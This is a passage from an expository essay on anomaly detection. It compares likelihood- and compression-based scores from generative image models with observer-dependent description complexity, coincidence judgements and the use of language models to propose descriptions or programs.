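Multiplying S by the number of values in the image gives the model's code length minus the compressed length, both in bits. This is the formula for randomness deficiency with a compressor in place of K. Up to a constant, this difference is a lower bound on the deficiency, as is the atypicality score, whose second code adapts to the instance.

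If the compressed files form a prefix code, the earlier limit on false alarms also applies to this total, but the limit only helps when the total is positive. In the example, both scores are negative. Ranking images by negative scores also requires assuming that the compressor misses about as much structure in one image as in another. JPEG2000's failure on handwritten digits suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong.

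The complexity of a single-colour image can be estimated without a file compressor. The model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns such an image 0.59 bits per number, or about 1,800 bits in total. Stating the colour takes only 24 bits, and a short instruction can apply it to every pixel, so the deficiency is nearly 1,800 bits. The model rates these images as the most normal, but a deficiency this large is overwhelming evidence against the model.

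House numbers take longer to describe, but Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a Glow model on SVHN, which can serve as the second code. It uses 2.06 bits per color value on new images of house numbers, or about 6,300 bits per image. That is 1,000 fewer than the CIFAR-10 model uses. If the CIFAR-10 model were the true source, a code fixed in advance would have a probability of at most 2^−1,000 of using that many fewer bits. The CIFAR-10 model is therefore a poor code for house numbers, which becomes clear when its code lengths for them are compared with the SVHN model's instead of with its own code lengths for animals.

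Training a model on house numbers requires knowing in advance that they will be the anomalies. A file compressor doesn't require this, but it compresses images much less well. Serrà and colleagues describe a compromise by Ren and others, who train a second model on randomly altered copies of the normal images so that it learns mainly their background. Serrà and colleagues quote an AUROC of 91.2 per cent for this method on house numbers.

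### A perfect density can still mislead

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density would be an unreliable score even if a model estimated it perfectly, because density depends on how one represents the data.

For example, suppose a machine cuts square plates whose sides are equally likely to have any length between 0 and 1 metre. If you record the side length, the density is the same for all plates and none looks anomalous. If you record the area a, the density is 1/(2√a). A plate with a side of 0.1 metres then has nine times the density of one with a side of 0.9 metres, so the largest plates look anomalous. If you record how many plates would fit along a metre, the density equals the square of the side length, so the smallest plates look anomalous. All three densities correctly describe the same plates.

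A change of representation lowers density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it squeezes them together. Le Lan and Dinh use this to prove that some reversible change of representation gives every instance a density equal to any desired score, provided the true density is positive everywhere and the score is continuous and stays above some positive constant. They also show that in two or more dimensions, a change can swap the densities of a normal instance and an anomaly while leaving the distribution the same. Converting the data to a standard bell curve therefore doesn't solve the problem, and neither does testing for typicality, which relies on the same densities.

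Le Lan and Dinh construct the representations in these proofs to make the detector fail, and they acknowledge that people rarely do this in practice. They reply that ordinary images have also passed through arbitrary steps, such as tuning the camera's sensor and shrinking the image to 32 × 32 pixels. Their result shows that no density score is guaranteed to work unless someone can justify the representation, but not that representing images as pixels causes house numbers to look normal.

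Dividing one density by another avoids the problem, because a change of representation multiplies both by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh mention the distribution implied by a compressor as one possible denominator, so this reasoning applies to the corrected score S. But the scores stay the same only if the compressor's distribution is converted along with the images. Running PNG on the converted images uses a different denominator and will give different scores.

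### Thin regions and local patterns

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can give images of house numbers a high density and still never generate one. The images may lie in a region so thin that it contains almost no probability.

They illustrate this with a model of points in three dimensions. Nearly all the probability lies on a flat sheet that measures σ in two directions and has a tiny thickness ε. The remaining share δ lies far away, along a thread of length σ and thickness ε in the other two directions. The density at the centre of the thread is about δσ/ε times that at the centre of the sheet. If σ is 1, δ is a millionth and ε is a billionth, the thread is 1,000 times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from it.

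Locating a point on the sheet to a precision of ε takes about 60 bits, 30 for each direction. A point on the thread takes 50 bits, 30 for its position and 20 because the thread is so improbable, so it has a shorter code than a point on the sheet. But a description that begins "on the thread" needs only about 30 bits plus a few for those words. The thread point's randomness deficiency is therefore close to 20 bits, while a typical point on the sheet has a deficiency near 0.

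Training does little to remove such a thread, because assigning it a millionth of the probability lengthens the code of each training instance by little more than a millionth of a bit. A model can therefore be nearly perfect on average and still have very wrong densities where it has no data.

Kamkari and colleagues use the term "local intrinsic dimension" for the number of directions in which the data extend around a point. It is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the thread. Their detector estimates this dimension from the trained model and accepts an image as normal only if both its likelihood and its dimension are high. They report that it matches or beats the best detectors built on the same types of model. The dimension also explains why the reversal occurs only for simpler images. If the unfamiliar images had more dimensions than the training data, a model that gave them a high density would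 assign them so much probability that it would have to generate some.

Like the correction by Serrà and colleagues, this method checks whether an image's code is short because the image is simple. An image that varies in few directions takes few numbers to describe once those directions are known.

The geometry doesn't explain why the thin regions contain house numbers in particular. For that, Kamkari and colleagues draw on earlier work on how the models are built, including *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). Normalizing flows, the family that Glow belongs to, convert an image into noise through a series of reversible steps. Their convolutional layers focus on fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in photos of both house numbers and animals, and even more so in plain images, so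 a model that relies on this similarity will give house numbers short codes without learning anything about digits.

If so, further training may improve the code without improving the detector. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows detect unfamiliar images at least as well as fully trained ones, and usually better. This is consistent with the finding that house numbers have shorter codes throughout training, because a detector can use the likelihood in ways other than flagging low values.

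### Errors in the estimate and errors in the definition

A better model would help only if the estimated density is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh mention research that attributes the whole reversal to estimation error, on the assumption that normal and anomalous images never overlap. The true density of house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs would then be zero, and any other value would be an error. Le Lan and Dinh object that even slight noise in the images would make the true density positive everywhere. That is correct, but the density of a house number would still be far lower than that of an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph, so the estimated densities for house numbers do seem to be wrong. The formula that predicts the reversal for every setting of a simplified Glow also supports this conclusion, because it suggests that no setting can represent the true distribution.

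The errors don't seem to be random, because averaging five models did not reduce them. Another method, WAIC, trains several models and penalizes images to which they assign different likelihoods. Its developers reported an AUROC of 100 per cent for house numbers, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its performance.

A better density estimate would not change the results for the bell curve or the plates, where the density was already exact. The problem there is defining an anomaly as an instance with low density. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds cases in which a worse density model makes a better detector. Suppose normal readings have mean 0, anomalous readings have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the normal readings ranks a reading by its distance from 0 and reaches an AUROC of 85.5 per cent.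 A model that wrongly puts the mean far below 0 ranks higher readings as more anomalous. This raises the AUROC to 92.1 per cent, because anomalous readings do tend to be higher. In another of the paper's experiments, making a bell-curve model of learned features gradually less accurate improved detection at every step.

By contrast, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that likelihood is "not inherently flawed", and blame the properties of pixel images instead. Their detector performed about as well as the best existing methods when they used a diffusion model to calculate likelihoods from the features of a pretrained network.

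The two results are compatible. A density score can work well if the representation spreads out the differences that matter and suppresses the rest, and a pretrained network may do this for common kinds of images. But Le Lan and Dinh's proofs apply to learned features as much as to pixels, so good results on one set of anomalies don't guarantee good results on the next. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also criticizes typicality tests, likelihood ratios and the complexity correction for reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers, which discards most of what the model has learned. It instead compares batches of images by the likelihoods at every node inside a model. This could separate groups of images with the same total code length, such as the celebrity faces and CIFAR-10 photographs that the typicality test could not tell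 apart.

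## Who decides which descriptions are short?

An instance's density depends on how one represents the data, and the length of its description depends on the language one uses. Changing the reference machine can completely change the result for a single face or log entry. This is the strongest objection to the complexity view, because it implies that whoever chooses the language decides which instances count as anomalies.

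### A one-bit word for an ordinary face

In *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019) imagine an ancient language in which the short word "chisen" stands for a particular irregular string of 30 coin flips. A speaker of that language could describe the string as briefly as we describe 30 zeros.

The same can happen with faces. In the earlier set of 2^20 faces, the shortest description of a face with no unusual feature is its number, which takes 20 bits, so its unexpectedness U is 0. If the vocabulary gains the codeword 0 as a name for this face, every other codeword gets a 1 in front so that the code remains a prefix code. The named face then takes 1 bit to describe, and its U rises to 19. The U of the face without an eyebrow drops from 10 to 9, because its feature now takes 9 bits instead of 8. A detector with this vocabulary would rank the ordinary face as far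 more anomalous than the face without an eyebrow.

The earlier limit on false alarms doesn't rule this out, because it restricts how many faces can have short descriptions, but not which ones. In a class of this size, it allows two faces to have a U of 19 or more, and only one does. Translating between the two vocabularies requires stating which face got the new word, which takes 20 bits. No face in the set can have a U above 20 in any vocabulary, so the translation can reverse any result.

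The objection matters less when there is more evidence. Single-colour images had a randomness deficiency of nearly 1,800 bits under the model trained on CIFAR-10. If describing "the same colour everywhere" took 200 more bits in another vocabulary, the deficiency would still be about 1,600 bits.

A defender of the complexity view could also count the bits needed to specify the vocabulary. There are 2^20 vocabularies that give one face a one-bit name, so specifying one of them takes 20 bits. Adding the name brings the description to 21 bits, and the ordinary face no longer counts as an anomaly. A detector can use several reasonable vocabularies together in the same way. Each description then needs extra bits to state which vocabulary it uses, 1 bit for two vocabularies and 10 bits for 1,024. But the critic can then ask which language determines how many bits each vocabulary takes to specify.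 Someone eventually has to choose a language, and that choice can't be settled by calculation.

### The observer's machine

Dessalles doesn't consider this a real problem for AI, because "the relevant machine generally comes with the problem". He wouldn't expect the human sense of simplicity to pick out the DNA sequences that have a function in a cell, so a program for studying DNA needs a different vocabulary. But he recommends giving a machine human preferences if people have to understand its results. Convolutional networks already have one of these preferences, since they can recognize an object wherever it appears in an image.

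His description complexity C already depends on the observer. *Only a few events can be concisely described* (Dessalles, 2008) adds a time limit, so C counts only descriptions the observer finds within a given time. Anyone who knows about numbers can see that 122333444455555 consists of each number n repeated n times. Finding the periodic pattern in the tiled floor of a Paris metro station may take longer. The same observer can therefore give an object different scores after two seconds and after an hour.

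The crayfish with 200 chromosomes astonishes a geneticist but not a layperson, which shows that surprise depends on the observer. Suppose that chromosome count is the 32nd most familiar animal feature for the geneticist and the 32,768th for the layperson. If the number of bits needed to name a feature is the logarithm of its rank, as Dessalles suggests, the geneticist needs 5 bits and the layperson needs 15. The layperson's 15 bits are enough to cancel the surprise of a count four standard deviations above the average. A crayfish specialist who compares the animal only with other crayfish may not be surprised either, even though the feature is familiar, if those crayfish have similar counts.

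None of these observers is wrong about the animal, so the user's purpose has to determine which one the detector imitates. This reasonably answers the objection, because nobody would build a factory vocabulary with a one-bit name for an arbitrary part. But it also means the detector is only as good as the observer it imitates.

### What a vocabulary can leave out

A vocabulary can combine words to describe defects that have no word of their own. Suppose it has 128 names for parts of a face, at 7 bits each, and 8 conditions such as "missing", "doubled" and "misplaced", at 3 bits each. These 136 words combine into 1,024 descriptions of 10 bits each. The detector can describe a missing eyebrow even if the people who compiled the list never thought of one. If four faces have this defect, U is 20 − 2 − 10 = 8.

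If the list doesn't include eyebrows, the detector has to describe the defect another way, such as a rectangle of bare skin. Specifying the four edges of a rectangle on a grid of 128 × 128 cells takes about 28 bits, which is more than the 20 bits needed to pick out any face by its number. This defect could therefore never raise an alarm, however clearly it was visible in the photograph.

Adding every imaginable feature to the vocabulary doesn't solve the problem, because longer lists need longer names. If all names are equally long, each takes 8 bits in a vocabulary of 256 features and 16 bits in one of 65,536. With the larger vocabulary, a feature shared by four faces in a class of 2^20 would have a U of only 2. A broad vocabulary can therefore describe defects that a narrow one can't, but it makes each defect weaker evidence. Dessalles's method needs some foresight, as do the statistical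 detectors he criticized, although its users only have to anticipate the kinds of parts and relations that may matter, not the defect itself.

Sometimes a new theory supplies the missing words. Griffiths (2004), in *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*, recounts how Edmond Halley noticed in 1695 that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed very similar paths, about 76 years apart. Newton's physics allowed a comet to travel in an ellipse and return, so Halley could describe one orbit instead of three. He predicted that the comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. Without the idea of a returning comet, he could not have explained the three similar paths so briefly.

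### Do people share a vocabulary?

If the observer determines the code, a model of human observers should predict what people find striking. Researchers have to fix the code lengths before the experiment, because otherwise they could choose lengths to fit any result.

Some events leave little room for choosing a vocabulary. In one of the stories that Dimulescu and Dessalles tested, the narrator has to pay part of the price of a new mobile phone because he has too few loyalty points. After he buys it, the phone company offers him 15,000 points. If such offers arrive about once every two months, generating the exact minute takes log2 86,400, or 16.4 bits. Describing it as ten minutes after the purchase takes only log2 10, or 3.3 bits, so the difference, U, is about 13. For an offer after one hour U is 10.5, and for one after two weeks it is about 2. Participants found ten minutes more interesting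 than one hour by 29 votes to 4, and one hour more interesting than two weeks by 28 to 6. Measuring in seconds instead of minutes would add the same number of bits to both lengths, so the choice of unit doesn't affect U.

Another story was about a town with 4,444, 4,000 or 3,856 inhabitants. Participants preferred 4,444 to 4,000 by 35 votes to 1. The theory predicts this preference because 4,444 can be described by naming one digit and copying it three times. This result depends on the notation. Someone who counted in twelves would write the same number as 26A4, with A for ten, and see no repetition.

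Dimulescu and Dessalles also checked a story about number plates with an ordinary file compressor. They had calculated by hand a U of 16 bits for 999 NNN 91 and 9.4 bits for 253 NNN 91. The compressor gave 9 and 2 bits. Both methods rank the plates in the same order, but a threshold of 10 bits would flag the first plate only under the hand calculation.

The experiment is a weaker test of the C(f) term, the length of the description needed to name a feature. Dimulescu and Dessalles describe the complexity of concepts as external to their model, and they had not yet tried to measure it. They also offered a prize to the participants who agreed most often with the majority, so some may have guessed what others would find interesting. They write that the option favoured by the theory ranked first in all but one story, but in their table of results the middle option ranks higher in three.

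Maguire and colleagues chose their code before testing it. They define surprise as randomness deficiency, and their code records the gaps between successive lottery numbers. A gap of 1 takes 2 bits, a gap of 4 takes 4 bits, and a gap of 9 or more takes 8 bits. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 therefore takes 12 bits, and 624 real draws of the Irish lottery averaged 30.9 bits.

They bought two tickets with randomly chosen numbers, which took 31 and 30 bits in this code. They mixed each ticket's numbers with four other sequences that took between 15 and 29 bits, and asked 130 students to rank the five sequences by how likely each was to be the real ticket. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time, but 64 per cent of the students identified the first ticket and 66 per cent the second. For the first ticket, the sequences that students ranked most likely averaged 28.2 bits, and those they ranked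 second to fifth averaged 25.6, 24.1, 21.8 and 18.4 bits.

This shows that people can use patterns to judge where a sequence came from. It is weaker evidence for this code, because the real ticket always had the longest description. The sequences with shorter descriptions also tended to have numbers close together, such as 14, 15, 18, 19, 20, 22, so a student who chose the most widely spread numbers would have done well.

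Maguire and colleagues presume that other codes would give similar results, but their own example of the Bulgarian lottery shows how much the choice of code can matter. The lottery drew 4, 15, 23, 24, 35 and 42 twice in a row. Those numbers take 36 bits in their code, more than the average Irish draw, so the code rates this famous coincidence as unusually random. Detecting the repeat requires a code that can refer to the previous draw.

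Part of the human vocabulary may develop before language. Sim and Xu (2013), in *Infants' Early Understanding of Coincidences*, showed eight-month-old infants a box with balls of six colours. An experimenter seemed to shake out four balls at random, one at a time, putting each back before the next. Every sequence of four colours had the same probability, 1 in 1,296, but the infants looked longer at four balls of the same colour (13.7 seconds on average) than at four different colours (10.2 seconds). When the experimenter instead took the balls from her pocket, a separate group of infants looked longer at the four different colours.

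Simplicity Theory can explain this reversal. A person can easily choose the same colour every time, so the repetition takes few bits to generate. However, each group had only 20 infants, and looking time is an indirect measure of surprise.

### Coincidences as evidence for a hidden cause

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, start from possible causes instead of descriptions. They define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the theory we currently favour, but not necessarily enough to make us accept it. If d is the event, h0 the current theory and h1 the alternative, Bayes' rule gives

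log2 (odds of h1 after seeing d) = log2 (P(d given h1) / P(d given h0)) + log2 (odds of h1 before)

The first term on the right measures the strength of the coincidence in bits. The second term is usually negative because the alternative seemed improbable beforehand.

Suppose an experiment gives 10 bits of evidence that a treatment works. If the treatment is a plausible form of genetic engineering with prior odds of 1 to 16, the odds become 64 to 1 in its favour. If the treatment is psychokinesis (moving things by thought) and the prior odds are one to a billion, they are still about a million to one against. Sim and Xu report that people in one of Griffiths and Tenenbaum's experiments reasoned similarly. They accepted a result as evidence for genetic engineering but dismissed equally strong support for psychokinesis as coincidence, though they found that support harder to dismiss once it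 became strong enough.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum use two episodes from London to show why a sense of coincidence can be useful or misleading. In 1854, the physician John Snow found that cholera deaths clustered tightly around a water pump on Broad Street, which supported his theory that infected water spread the disease. During the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters. R. D. Clarke later divided 144 square miles of south London into small squares and counted the 537 bombs that fell there. The counts fitted what one would expect if they had fallen at random. Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude from their experiments that people judge the strength of a coincidence well, and that their mistakes come from overestimating how plausible a new cause is.

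The Bayesian formula resembles Dessalles's. If a cause h has a prior probability of 2^−C(h), its final odds in bits are roughly the strength of the evidence minus C(h), just as U is the rarity of a feature minus C(f). But C(h) measures how implausible a cause is, whereas C(f) measures how many bits it takes to mention a feature. Someone who knows the word "psychokinesis" might need 14 bits to mention it, while its prior probability of one in a billion corresponds to 30 bits. A detector that relies on ease of mention will therefore overrate familiar but implausible explanations.

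The Bayesian calculation, however, needs an alternative to evaluate. Maguire and colleagues raise this objection against another Bayesian theory, which measures surprise by how much an observation shifts belief among a set of hypotheses. If a brick comes through the window, people are surprised because they had not considered the possibility. It also seems unnatural to compare a car's odometer reading of 66,666 km with hypotheses about all the other readings. A short description can show that something may be wrong before anyone has an explanation. Maguire and colleagues acknowledge that the two approaches are equivalent in the limit. *Subjective randomness as statistical inference* (2018) connects them by treating judgements of randomness as inferences about the process that generated an event.

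### Short is not the same as important

The odometer also shows why a high score need not matter. Four of the five digits in 66,666 repeat the one before, which saves 4 × log2 10, or about 13 bits. A detector with a threshold of 10 bits would therefore raise an alarm. One reading in 10,000 has five identical final digits, so a company that checks the odometers of 10,000 vans once a day would get about one such alarm daily, and none would indicate a fault.

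Such alarms can take a lot of work to investigate. On 11 September 2002, a year after the attacks on the World Trade Center, the New York lottery drew the numbers 9, 1 and 1. Griffiths and Tenenbaum note that this was only a 1-in-1,000 coincidence, yet the authorities began an internal investigation. Maguire and colleagues add the example of a cloud shaped like a dog, which people notice at once but have no reason to explain.

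The company can reduce these unwanted alarms by assigning a longer codeword to repeated digits. If it adds 5 bits, U for these readings falls from 13 to 8 and the alarms stop. Code lengths can thus reflect what the user cares about as well as what is easy to describe. The limit on false alarms holds even if the user chooses the lengths poorly, provided the code is changed before the next readings are seen.

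Changing the code doesn't help detect fraud that resembles ordinary behaviour. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card to buy groceries for 43 euros at the owner's usual shop on a Saturday. Every short description of the payment also fits thousands of others, so its U is about 0. If the thief copied the owner's habits perfectly, the payments would be just as probable under fraud as under honest use, so they would provide no evidence on the Bayesian account either. Neural detectors given only the payments have the same limit. The bank would need other data, such as the location of the owner's phone, and a vocabulary that can express "card and phone in different cities".

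An investigator deciding which records to check needs to consider both the probability of a harmful cause and the cost of missing it. Suppose record A has a 1 per cent chance of indicating a fraud of 100,000 euros, while record B has a 50 per cent chance of indicating a billing error of 20 euros. The expected loss is 1,000 euros for A and 10 euros for B, even if B has the much shorter description. U can help estimate these probabilities, but it contains no information about the losses.

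### Networks that propose, counts that judge

Compiling a vocabulary by hand is slow, and people will leave things out. A language model has learned from descriptions of many objects and faults, so it could propose features for a detector to evaluate. A program would then count how many members of the reference class have each feature and subtract the feature's description length. A bad proposal would do little harm, because the program rejects any feature the instance lacks, and U is low for a feature that many other instances share.

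As with any other code, the lengths of descriptions have to be fixed before the model receives the instance. One solution is to set a description's length to −log2 p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to it before receiving any of the data. The model can still use the instance to propose a description.

Descriptions in ordinary language may be too long for this, though. Picking out one member of a class of a million takes about 20 bits. If each word takes about 6 bits, a three-word description uses 18 of them, leaving at most 2. The model would have to use a more compact language, such as the 136 words for faces.

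Descriptions can be longer when the model compares two datasets, because a program can test the proposals on data that the model has not seen. Suppose a company wants to know how this week's log differs from last week's, so it shows the model half of each log and asks for 32 features that might separate them. One feature appears in 1 per cent of last week's entries and in 30 of 1,000 unseen entries from this week, where 10 would be expected. The earlier code, which records the number of ones and their positions, then saves about 13 bits. Choosing the best of 32 features takes 5 bits, however long their descriptions are, so about 8 bits of evidence remain. This calculation treats last week's rate as exact and the entries as independent, which real log entries often aren't.

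The model could also write detection rules as short programs, for example one that flags logins by an automated account outside its scheduled hours. If normal entries trigger the rule with probability 2^−17 and it is one of 32 rules written in advance, identifying the rule takes 5 bits, so a new entry that triggers it scores 17 − 5 = 12 bits. An analyst can read the rule and discard it if it makes no sense. But these rules only cover anomalies the model predicted. To find a new kind of defect in a single instance, the model has to process that instance first, and the detector then has to subtract the description's full length in bits from the score.

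### Can language models find short programs?

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave language models sequences of numbers and asked for the shortest program that outputs each one. The test runs each program to check its output, so a model can't get credit for a pattern that isn't in the sequence. If a program fails, the test stores the original sequence instead, and 1 extra bit records whether it stored the program or the sequence.

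One of their examples is a sequence of 74 numbers between 0 and 255, which takes 592 bits to write out. It begins with 22 irregular numbers, continues with series that rise in steps of three, one and five, and ends by repeating part of the beginning. The file compressor gzip can't shorten it. Encoding it using a language model's predictions of each next number takes 416 bits. A program in a small language designed for such sequences takes 320 bits, of which 181 are for the irregular numbers.

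The models that Yoran and colleagues tested often failed to find such programs. On short excerpts of sound recordings, Wikipedia text and human DNA, Llama-3.1-405B's programs produced the wrong output 78 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's 40 per cent. On artificial sequences built from simple rules, Llama-3.1-405B failed about 66 per cent of the time, and the paper gives two figures for GPT-4o, 45 and 55 per cent. Some programs were too simple to produce the sequence, and others repeated it in a needlessly complicated way.

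Yoran and colleagues trained a much smaller model on up to a million pairs of artificial sequences and their programs. It did better than the large models on new artificial sequences but poorly on real data. The programming language also affected the results, because a simple code designed for the small language encoded programs in fewer bits than gzip did. Even with an automatic test, then, someone's choice of code partly determined which sequences counted as compressible.

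The large models date from 2024, so their failure rates are weak evidence of what models could do in late 2026. The task is also harder than finding an anomaly, because a program has to reproduce every number in the sequence.

### Structure from a few examples

In 2019, Dessalles thought that continuing the series 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 was far beyond AI programs unless they could find the answer on the web. He wrote that a statistical system might suggest 4, 4, 3, 4 because the series contains mostly 4s and some 3s. When a referee pointed to recent successes with recurrent networks, Dessalles acknowledged that networks can detect some structures, but he still held in the published essay that they are unsuited to problems whose structure is partly new.

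His example was the letter puzzle "If abc becomes abd, what does ppqqrr become?" Most people answer ppqqss, which follows from the short rule "increase the last item" if each pair of letters counts as one item. Replacing only the last letter gives ppqqrs, which ignores the pairs. Dessalles (2022) used the same puzzle and a similar number series in a talk, *Some current limits of Machine Learning and beyond*, and described neural networks as interpolation machines.

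ARC-AGI-2 tests this ability with puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary between puzzles, so memorizing earlier answers isn't enough. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, listed OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

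This is strong evidence against the claim that neural networks can't find new structure from a few examples. It doesn't show that the networks Dessalles knew in 2019 could have done so, because current models can work through intermediate steps before they answer. Developers may also have trained their models on many similar coloured-grid puzzles, which may account for part of the score.

The result makes it more plausible that a model for anomaly detection could propose a description nobody had prepared. But the puzzles are easier than anomaly detection in several ways. The solver knows that there is a rule and sees examples chosen to reveal it, whereas most log entries or machine parts have nothing special about them. The grids also consist of clearly separate coloured cells, whereas in a photograph a model must first identify what is there. The vision-language models that miscounted the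 legs of altered animals failed at this step.

A high success rate on puzzles also doesn't measure how often a model finds patterns where there are none. A model that did so for 1 per cent of 2^20 ordinary records would report more than 10,000 of them. Requiring a U of at least 13 bits would leave at most 128 records to check. A defect that four records share has a rarity of 18 bits, so it would pass this threshold only if its description in the vocabulary took 5 bits or fewer.
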